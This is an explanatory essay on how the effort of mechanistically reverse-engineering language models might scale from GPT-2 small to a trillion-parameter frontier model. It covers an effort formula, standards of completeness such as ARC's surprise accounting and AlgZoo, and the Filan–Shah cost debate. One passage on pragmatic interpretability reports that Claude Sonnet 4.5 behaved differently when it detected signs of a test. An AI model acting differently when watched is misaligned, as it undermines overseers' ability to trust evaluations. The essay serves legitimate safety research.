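# How interpretability effort scales from small models to frontier models

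## What has to be assumed to extrapolate effort from a small model to a large one?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers design a training process, and that process, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers compute. Many of its most detailed results come from small models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, can be thousands of times larger.

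No one has completely reverse-engineered a frontier model, so any estimate of the work involved is an extrapolation from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an "interpretability labor bottleneck": people traced the workings of GPT-2 by hand, but frontier models contain far too much for that. Estimating the size of this bottleneck requires assumptions about how much work the small model took, which measure of model size the effort depends on, and how steeply it rises with that measure.

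In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the researcher Chris Olah, who first used it in public in 2020, and find four meanings in use. These range from only research that establishes how a network's internal parts cause its output to all interpretability research on AI. Effort estimates concern reverse engineering, which an early definition from 2021 compared to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

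### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) lists its size as about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons.

A model's parameters are numbers that are set in training and then stay fixed, and the model uses them to compute new numbers, called activations, for every input. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer of GPT-2 small has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For example, a head might carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the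 768 activations at each position to 3,072 intermediate values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result back to 768. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, with 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in total.

The residual stream connects all of them. It is the running list of 768 numbers at each position, and every head and every MLP takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as a sum:

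residual stream = initial token representation + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Because the parts' outputs are only added together, a researcher can isolate what one part contributed. This also lets any part influence any later part, however many layers lie between them.

The size ratio between a small model and a large one depends on which parameters are counted. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the web calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives a total of 124,439,808, with 38.6 million in the table that converts tokens into numbers, 28.3 million in attention and 56.7 million in the MLPs. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, describes the same network as an 80-million-parameter model, which is roughly the count without the conversion table. A trillion-parameter model is about 8,000 times as large by the first count and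 12,500 times as large by the second.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents internally. The colour red could be one. A model usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which here means a particular mix of the 768 numbers. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that boosting or suppressing a feature must change the behaviour that goes with it.

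A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so counting neurons does not give the number of features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons. If it holds, nobody can work out how many features a model has from its dimensions alone.

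To pull features out of the mixture, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A dictionary 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream would have 24,576 entries. The researcher chooses that multiple, so the number of entries is not a count of the model's features.

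A circuit is the set of model parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that John's name occurs twice, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Other researchers build circuits out of features instead of attention heads.

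*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network's computation. Heads have mixed roles just as neurons do, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. So although heads and layers are easy to count, they may be the wrong units. Features are probably closer to the right unit but are much harder to count.

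### The effort formula

The extrapolation itself fits on one line:

effort on the large model = F + E0 × (S_large / S_small)^b

F is one-off work on methods, such as inventing a technique or writing the software, which takes the same effort whatever the model's size. E0 is the baseline effort, the number of researcher-years assumed for the small model (a researcher-year is one person working full time for a year, or 2,000 hours). S is the scaling variable, the measure of model size assumed to drive effort. The scaling exponent b sets how steeply effort grows with S, and the ratio raised to the power b is the growth factor.

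Suppose the small model took 2 researcher-years and the large one is 10 times its size.

| Scaling exponent b | Growth factor | Researcher-years if F = 0 | Researcher-years if F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 68.2 |

Without one-off work, the bottom row is ten times the top row, because raising a ratio to the power 1.5 instead of 0.5 multiplies the result by the ratio. At a size ratio of 1,000, the growth factor is about 32 with an exponent of 0.5 and about 32,000 with an exponent of 1.5. An error in b that hardly matters when extrapolating between models of similar size can outweigh everything else when extrapolating from GPT-2 small to a frontier model. F matters most when the growth factor is low.

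An exponent b of 1 means that each unit of the large model takes as much work to explain as a unit of the small one, and that what researchers already know doesn't reduce that work. If it did, b would be below 1. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. Features often come in families, such as "this word in that language", so one explanation may cover many features. And if different models learn the same features, work on one model carries over to the next. Olah calls these ideas highly speculative.

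Interactions between parts, by contrast, would raise b. A model with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs of parts, so b would approach 2 if someone had to check every pair. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis can also scale poorly because the relevant computation in large models may be spread over many components, and because complex behaviours unfold over long stretches of output, where they are hard to isolate.

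E0 is also hard to isolate because a finished study rarely separates it from F. While finding their circuit, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which swaps in activations from a different input along chosen routes through the network to see which routes the output depends on. The hours spent inventing path patching belong to F, and the hours spent applying it belong to E0. If a hypothetical study took one researcher-year, all of it baseline effort, and the growth factor is 1,000, the large model needs 1,000 researcher-years. If half of that year went into the method, the large model needs 500.5.

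The formula also uses one exponent for several kinds of work. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and testing whether the descriptions are right. There is no reason to expect the effort for each to grow at the same rate. The ratio also makes sense only if the work on both models meets the same standard of completeness.

That leaves S. The candidates are:

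- parameters, on the assumption that every number training sets adds its share of work;
- features, on the assumption that researchers have to identify and explain each property the model represents;
- distinct behaviours, on the assumption that each thing the model can do needs its own investigation;
- layers and the interactions between them, on the assumption that the work lies in following a computation through its successive steps.

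### The illustrative frontier model

The formula requires the size of a large model, which laboratories rarely publish. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, a score of zero for disclosing basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. The example here is therefore a hypothetical frontier model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 layers and 100 attention heads per layer, or 10,000 heads in total. These figures are assumptions, chosen partly because they are round.

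They don't seem outlandish compared with the figures that some developers publish. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of an older open model, Mistral Large. The figures for two big Chinese models from 2026 come from Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* and DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro. The figures for V4 Pro's layers and heads come from the reference page *deepseek v4 pro*.

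| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 88 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 128 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 96 |
| Illustrative frontier model | 1 trillion | 100 | 100 |

Depth does not track parameter count. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 13 times the parameters of Mistral Large but fewer layers. The illustrative frontier model has about 8,000 times the parameters of GPT-2 small, but only 69 times the heads and 8 times the layers. Even with b held at 1, measuring size in parameters instead of layers therefore makes the growth factor almost a thousand times larger.

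Scaling effort by a ratio of sizes also assumes that the large model is a bigger copy of the small one, but the newest models are designed differently. *Kimi K3* is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters are in 896 separate blocks per layer, and it uses 16 of those blocks for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. It is unclear whether effort should scale with the active parameters or with all of them. The active count seems more natural for explaining a single answer, but an account of the whole model would have to cover every block. Both Chinese developers have also changed the residual connections, the part of the design that makes GPT-2 small convenient to analyze. Tools that rely on simple addition may need rework, which would increase F.

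### Why anyone wants the number

The strongest reason to want complete reverse engineering is safety. Developers want to be able to say that a model will never lie to or manipulate its users, but no finite set of tests can establish a "never". Olah suggests that researchers might be able to make claims about all of a model's behaviour by enumerating a complete set of its features. He presents this as a vague hope that depends on solving both superposition and scale. An estimate of the effort required would help show whether the problem of scale can be solved. One rich laboratory could staff a project that took hundreds of researcher-years, but a project that took millions could not be done by human labour alone.

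An estimate of how effort scales also bears on how to divide a research budget. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims only to help with a concrete safety problem. Their example of the pragmatic kind is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers suppressed this awareness by adjusting the model's activations along a single direction, without fully explaining how the awareness worked. Pragmatic work can already produce results like this, so the case for also funding ambitious work depends a good deal on how much it would cost.

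Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends ambitious interpretability while conceding that full understanding may not be possible. He proposes working up gradually, because researchers would learn a lot from an interpretable GPT-1 about how to get an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because a model inherits much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Another gave a rough effort estimate, calling an approach promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour.

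AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. More researcher-years would not answer this objection, because they could produce a longer explanation when the problem is that it is already too long. Anyone who uses the effort formula assumes that a short enough explanation exists.

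## What counts as finished, and what have small models cost so far?

The baseline effort E0 is undefined until someone decides what counts as a finished explanation of the small model. Researchers use several standards, and the choice of standard determines how much work the small model takes and suggests which measure of size that work will grow with.

### Standards of completeness

The most demanding standard requires a person to be able to answer any question about the model, including how it would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. To determine whether a model would ever reveal a password, for example, a researcher has to know how all its parts affect each other, because some other part might in rare cases override the one that normally withholds the password. This standard therefore favours layers and their interactions as the scaling variable.

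A more modular standard is a complete list of the model's features, with a checked description of each. Effort then grows with the number of features almost by definition. Gao proposes a strict check in which researchers use only the written descriptions to predict when each feature is active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Sparse autoencoders, the usual source of such lists, leave a lot out. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one at a single layer usually drops a language model to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. That test uses the autoencoder's own activations, and activations predicted from written descriptions would presumably do worse.

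Many researchers settle for explaining a stated share of performance. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. To grade an explanation of one part, researchers replace the part with something simpler and compare losses:

share explained = (L_average − L_explanation) / (L_average − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the untouched model. L_average is the loss when the part always gives its average output, and L_explanation is the loss when the part does only what the explanation predicts. If these are 3.00, 3.20 and 3.05, the explanation covers 75% of what the part contributes.

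*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 debate between researchers, gives some typical scores. One participant's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text, this head makes that word less likely. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%. For induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text, the participants estimated that a strict form of that rule recovers 10 to 20%.

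They disagreed about how high the share has to be. By this measure GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, because basics such as grammar account for most of the improvement in loss. An explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover nothing that sets GPT-4 apart. One participant roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% could miss the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and wanted about 99%. Another replied that the safety-relevant difference lies in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right, so an average over all text measures it poorly. The same participant thought that listing every feature to rule out a deceptive one would need something like 99.9%.

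Defining "finished" as explaining a given share of a model's performance favours the number of distinct behaviours as the scaling variable. A model lowers its loss by getting better at many separate things, and researchers can explain the most common ones first. The last few percentage points contain the rare and advanced behaviours, and a frontier model has far more of those. Explaining 90% of performance is therefore a different standard for a frontier model than for GPT-2 small, but the effort formula works only if the standard is the same for both.

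### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a standard that does not depend on anyone picking a percentage. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

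The first term counts the facts about the model that the explanation had to include and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still looks given the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) analyzes a logic circuit with eight inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each of those outputs is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads.

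| What the explanation notices | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row gives the solution. One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, and "this or its opposite" is always true. The third row shows why partial progress is hard to interpret. Fifteen more bits of observation improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the solution depended on them.

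For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. If the total is no larger than that number, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this full understanding. A lookup table can meet this standard if the network has memorised its answers and nothing shorter explains them.

This standard favours parameters, because the bits that store the parameters are an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. For the illustrative frontier model, at 16 bits per parameter, the limit is 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. An explanation nearly that long could in principle pass, but no person could read it, so a model might be fully understood in ARC's sense while nobody can answer questions about it. The count also depends on choices such as counting one bit for the OR gate, which assumes that the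 gate could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal chances.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies the standard to networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a small internal state. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

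An explanation here is an estimate of the network's accuracy that researchers derive from its parameters instead of from running it on examples. ARC also checks whether such an estimate is at least as close to the truth as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation, a test it considers easier than surprise accounting.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of understanding |
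|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | "more-or-less" full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The 10-parameter network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to identify the smaller one. It gives each position a score and picks the higher. ARC proved that the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal but match only to about one part in 2,048, which causes the errors. The geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

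The bits add up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of four parameters is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions;
- about 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks that training plausibly used about as many bits, since it had to tune the coefficients in those two regions until they nearly matched, but this estimate is partly a judgement, even in the cleanest case.

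Going through the regions one by one works only because there are few of them, and their number grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified the roles of five of the 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three each subtract the latest number from a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two leave out one recent number. ARC then built a network by hand that extends this idea to all ten positions and reaches 99% accuracy with 22 neurons. This did not reveal how the trained network does the task, because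 most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the errors from ARC's approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC would regard an estimate that merely matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

Readers took up the challenge in the comments. One found that four of the neurons nearly follow a simple formula in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the maximum occurred. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in what those neurons pass on, but the commenter had not yet looked at ten of the others. Keane found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so the network uses all of them. By February 2026 he had described a state that moves along a spiral over time. The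 state's angle encodes a position in the list, and a smaller correction separates the largest number from the second-largest. His calculation needs a different linear map for each ordered pair of positions these two numbers can occupy, or 90 maps for a list of ten. Another commenter asked him to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them.

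Work like this is not yet finished by ARC's standard, though it might look nearly finished under a share-of-performance standard. ARC argues that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before people can fully understand language models with billions. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a full explanation of a language model would have to include the mechanism it uses for them.

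Researchers can also disagree about how a tiny model works after someone has apparently explained it. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a small network, and both papers had passed peer review. The effort of explaining a model includes checking the explanation.

### The white-box estimation challenge

In 2026 ARC also began to approach the problem through untrained networks. It launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd, in which contestants estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs, within a fixed compute budget. White-box methods calculate this average from the weights, instead of running the network many times and averaging the outputs as black-box methods do. ARC considers white-box estimation hard for trained networks "even for tiny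 models". It plans to develop good methods for random networks first and then adapt them to each step of training.

ARC already had white-box methods that beat sampling on very wide networks, but they break down as depth grows. The networks in Phase 1 of the contest had 32 layers and 2.1 million parameters, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a participant, describes a new purely analytic method that cut the error of an earlier one by 77%. Its error was still about eight times that of running the network on a well-chosen set of inputs. One team also used calculation to correct a sampling estimate, which reduced the error by about 18%. For Phase 2, which closed on October 17, 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and halved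 their depth, partly to give analytic methods a better chance.

This work belongs to F in the effort formula, the one-off effort of developing methods. A successful algorithm would use computation where AlgZoo used researchers' time. The contest also shows that parameter count can be a poor measure of difficulty. The Phase 1 networks have almost 5,000 times as many parameters as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain, yet people can make useful estimates about them because random weights contain no learned structure.

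### Can anyone finish?

Gao accepts that no one has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding, but doesn't think the field needs one yet. The strongest metrics researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing technique, so for now they can make progress on weaker metrics and tighten them later. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger. A programmer who only prints a few values at a time gets a patchy and often misleading picture, while a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also give some warning before it stops working on a new kind of model. These are good reasons to start, but they don't help estimate E0, because a score of zero doesn't show how much work remains.

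The commenter who called full human understanding unattainable also considered weaker goals. One was for a person to look up the relevant details for each question instead of holding the whole model in mind. Being certain of the answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Another was to accept a good heuristic argument in place of certainty. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but pointed to two practical obstacles. In some models, when researchers switch off one part, later parts make up for it. Some attention heads also counteract the answer that the rest of the model favours. The commenter saw little reason to keep calling the goal ambitious if it had become this modest, but still wanted most of the research to continue.

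Whether an explanation counts as finished depends on whether it must rule out hidden structure. A proof about a network must do so by putting a worst-case bound on every interaction between the network's parts, even the incidental ones, so ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It proposes instead to assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. An explanation of this kind can be finished without containing every detail, but a later discovery may overturn it.

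Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, concluded in 2025 that the field's most ambitious version is probably dead. He saw no path to understanding AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones. His objection is partly about time, so an estimate of the effort required is directly relevant. He still expects interpretability to be useful as one safeguard among several, and his team prefers projects that can succeed without high-confidence explanations.

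Christopher Potts is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he responds to the worry that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not discouraged. The comparison supports continuing the research more than it supports expecting to finish it, since biologists have not completely explained even a single cell.

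In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, says a mechanistic explanation very likely exists even for a model like GPT-5.6. He thinks there is a less than even chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. If it is not much harder, the effort needed for an explanation would roughly follow the effort needed for training, and computers would do most of the work. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%.

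### A baseline for GPT-2 small

No one appears to have published a total for the effort spent interpreting GPT-2 small, let alone an estimate of the effort needed to finish. Papers list their authors but seldom include the hours worked. The paper on the indirect-object circuit, for example, has five authors and covers one narrow behaviour.

Work on the copy-suppression head gives a rough estimate of the time needed to study every head in GPT-2 small. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* credited the work to three junior researchers in one round of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. If each of them worked on it full-time for ten weeks, the head took 30 researcher-weeks, or about 0.6 researcher-years. At that rate, the model's 144 heads would take about 86 researcher-years. If practice and reusable software cut the time per head to a tenth, they would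 take about 9.

A baseline effort of 10 to 100 researcher-years is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the ten weeks are a guess, and a single head may not be typical.

The range is probably too low for complete reverse engineering. It only covers explanations up to roughly the 77% that the copy-suppression explanation achieved, and it excludes the MLPs, which have twice as many parameters as the attention heads. A 2026 study of GPT-2 small's final MLP layer shows how little of the MLPs anyone has explained. It names the roles of 27 neurons, less than 1% of the layer, and leaves about 3,040 entangled. The model has 12 such layers.

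Unfinished work like this can give only a lower bound on E0. Dividing the hours spent by the fraction completed (here, multiplying the hours for the 27 neurons by 114) could underestimate the total for the layer, because researchers tend to explain the clearest parts first. The neurons that remain entangled may take much longer each, or may not be separable at all. The hours already spent are a minimum only after subtracting the time spent inventing methods, and only as long as nobody finds a faster method.

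The same problem affects the scaling exponent, b. Suppose the work on ARC's 32-parameter network took one researcher-month, and the work on the 432-parameter network has taken 24 so far and isn't finished. The second network is 13.5 times larger, so b must be greater than log 24 / log 13.5, or about 1.2. No one could tell how much greater until the work was finished.

The baseline also depends heavily on the standard. If the 32-parameter network had taken one week and effort grew in proportion to parameters, fully understanding GPT-2 small in ARC's sense would take about 78,000 researcher-years. The assumed range of 10 to 100 can only apply to a much looser standard. Under ARC's standard, GPT-2 small cannot serve as the baseline, because it has about 288,000 times as many parameters as the network ARC could not finish. That gap is much larger than the one between GPT-2 small and the illustrative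 frontier model, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

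## What if effort grows with the number of parameters?

Parameters are the default scaling variable, mainly because they are easy to count. A researcher with a model's files can get the exact number without any theory of how the model works, whereas the number of features depends on how the researcher looks for them.

A better argument for measuring effort by parameters is that an account covering all of them would leave nothing out. Training changes only the parameters, so they must contain any fact or skill the model learned from it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda called it an enormous advantage that researchers can see every parameter and every activation, even though they don't yet know what the numbers mean.

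Lee Sharkey builds on this in a method he describes in the podcast episode AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The method splits a network into components, each a list with one number for every parameter. An optimiser adjusts the components until they add up to the original network, while also trying to use as few of them as possible on any one input and to keep each one simple. The sum guarantees that nothing is left out, but it isn't enough by itself, because a single component identical to the whole network would also add up correctly without explaining anything.

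If the method works, people have to explain components, and a network may have far fewer of those than parameters. So the parameter count limits how much there can be to explain, but it doesn't determine how much work each parameter takes. Even among the tiny networks of AlgZoo, ARC more or less explained one with 32 parameters but got stuck on one with 432.

### The growth factor

The illustrative frontier model has about 8,065 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. If effort grows with parameter count, the scaling exponent determines how much more effort the larger model needs.

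| Scaling exponent b | Growth factor | Work per parameter, compared with GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | one ninetieth |
| 1 | 8,065 | the same |
| 1.5 | 724,000 | 90 times as much |

The last column shows what each exponent implies. If the exponent is 0.5, nearly all of the large model's parameters must repeat something researchers have already understood. If it is 1.5, a parameter in the large model takes 90 times as long to explain as one in GPT-2 small, presumably because it interacts with so many others.

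### Filan and Shah on the cost of understanding

In 2020 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online post that developers should be able to check whether a powerful AI system is dangerous before they deploy it. He hoped they would do this through mechanistic transparency, which means understanding how the system computes its outputs. Rohin Shah, who edited a weekly newsletter on AI alignment, replied that this seemed "incredibly difficult to achieve". In the comments, the two tried to work out how the effort would scale.

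Shah thought that in the best case a network would divide into modules that people can understand one at a time. Effort would then grow linearly with the complexity of the model, and understanding might remain a constant share of the total cost. He considered faster growth more likely, because he didn't expect such modules to be easy to find, even where they exist. Understanding would then take up a growing share of the cost. He estimated that understanding already made up over 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understand mechanistically.

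Filan said this basically seemed right, and that it was why he was researching how to make networks modular and how to find the modules they already have. He thought it was an open question whether mechanistic transparency is possible, and that nobody knew how hard it was because so few people had tried.

Shah then argued that even if this research worked out perfectly and effort grew only linearly, a system that people understood might still cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, which he considered prohibitive. Filan agreed that 100 times was probably somewhat too expensive. But he thought the figure was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image recognition, because that work had also taught researchers what to look for. In terms of the effort formula, he was saying that part of the effort was F, the one-off work on methods, which would not recur.

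It turned out that Shah had "pulled a number out of nowhere". In an issue of his newsletter from the same year, Shah (2020), in *The Precipice we're standing at*, had welcomed a trend of people stating numbers, even made-up ones, because numbers make it easier to find the important disagreements. He now replaced his invented figure with a rough estimate, and it came out far higher:

- cost of understanding one image classifier: about 10 researcher-years at $250,000 each, or $2.5 million;
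- cost of training a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: about $50;
- ratio: 50,000.

He also listed reasons why the ratio might be too high.

| What the $50 may leave out | Shah's correction to the ratio |
|---|---|
| Researchers' time spent on training the model | at most a factor of 2, because computing would soon cost more than staff |
| The extra cost of less efficient training code | none, because developers of expensive systems will already have made these savings |
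| Trial runs to choose the training settings | at most a factor of 2, because developers can automate the search |
| Collecting the data | perhaps a factor of 10, though he didn't know how to account for it |

Applying all the corrections at full strength reduces the ratio by a factor of 40, to 1,250, which is still more than ten times the figure he made up.

The figure of 10 researcher-years is the weakest part of the estimate. It is a guess, and it includes time spent inventing the methods, as Filan's objection implies. But the work also did not produce a finished explanation. Shah himself described the team, led by Chris Olah, as "maybe getting close to a mechanistic-ish understanding" after several years. Some of the group's earlier work, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, named each neuron in an image classifier after the input that activates it most. Such a name describes what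 a neuron responds to but not how the network computes the response. AI Frontiers later counted this line of research among the interpretability projects whose findings have not held up. That verdict is harsh, but even on a kinder one, a finished explanation would have cost more than $2.5 million.

Shah's ratio also leaves out several difficulties that he thought would get worse as AI systems improved. He argued that people already have concepts for what today's systems do, but may have none for what a superhuman system does. Filan saw no way around this and only hoped that concepts learned from one system would help with the next. Shah added that images are an unusually easy case, because people are used to looking at them. Filan thought this mattered little, since specialists usually understand the data their systems take in and can work forward from there, module by module. Shah replied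 that AI would become superhuman sooner in areas that don't come naturally to people, such as DNA or protein folding.

They also disagreed about whether image classifiers are easier to interpret than other systems. Shah expected most other systems to be harder, especially those that outperform people, and cited a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Filan expected planning to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down as mathematics, and thought this much less likely for image recognition. If he was right, $2.5 million may be too high a starting point for some parts of a language model.

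Another worry was that every simplified description misses something, and the errors add up when descriptions build on each other. Filan proposed retraining each module until it fits its description. If this were done separately for each module, any remaining errors should be unrelated to each other, and would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah pointed out that developers could run the description in place of the module, if it was fast enough. He guessed that this wouldn't work very well, because he doubted that good descriptions without gaps exist.

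Shah had opened by saying that, despite his training in computer science, he didn't understand how a laptop works mechanistically, even though people design laptops to be understandable. Filan answered that no single person has to understand all of it, as long as the manufacturer's staff understand the intermediate parts almost completely and know how they combine. Shah accepted that laptops are transparent in this sense and dropped the example. He also agreed that a team could reach the same kind of understanding of a neural network by building it up from small modules and studying each one before adding the next. But he had thought Filan was proposing to train the whole network at once while encouraging it to become modular. Researchers would then have to find the modules afterwards, and Shah expected that step to make effort grow faster than linearly.

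### Understanding compared with training

Filan questioned whether linear growth would keep the effort to understand a network in the same ratio to the effort to train it. Each training step takes time in proportion to the size of the network, and a larger network probably needs more steps, so training effort should grow faster than linearly. Shah found this plausible and conceded that the effort to understand a network could then grow more slowly than the effort to train it, though his other reasons made him doubt that it would.

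To put a number on this, Filan turned to a study of language models that OpenAI had published that year. As the blog post *scaling laws* recounts, Kaplan and colleagues trained a large set of models and found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* emphasises how small the exponents are, so that even modest improvements require enormous increases in resources. Filan used these two relations, with N for parameters and C for the cost of computation:

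loss ∝ N^−0.08 when only the number of parameters limits the model

loss ∝ C^−0.05 when only the cost limits it

If a model's loss is proportional to both N^-0.08 and C^-0.05, where N is the number of parameters and C is the amount of computation, then N^0.08 is proportional to C^0.05, and so C is proportional to N^(0.08/0.05), or N^1.6. For example, halving the loss takes 2^12.5, or about 5,800, times as many parameters and 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation, and 5,800^1.6 is about a million.

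Filan said it was "not at all obvious" to him that the two relations can be equated like this. His doubt was reasonable, because one relation applies when the developer has as much computation as the model can use and the other applies when computation is limited, so the same loss may correspond to a different model size in each. Shah still called the result a pretty reasonable estimate.

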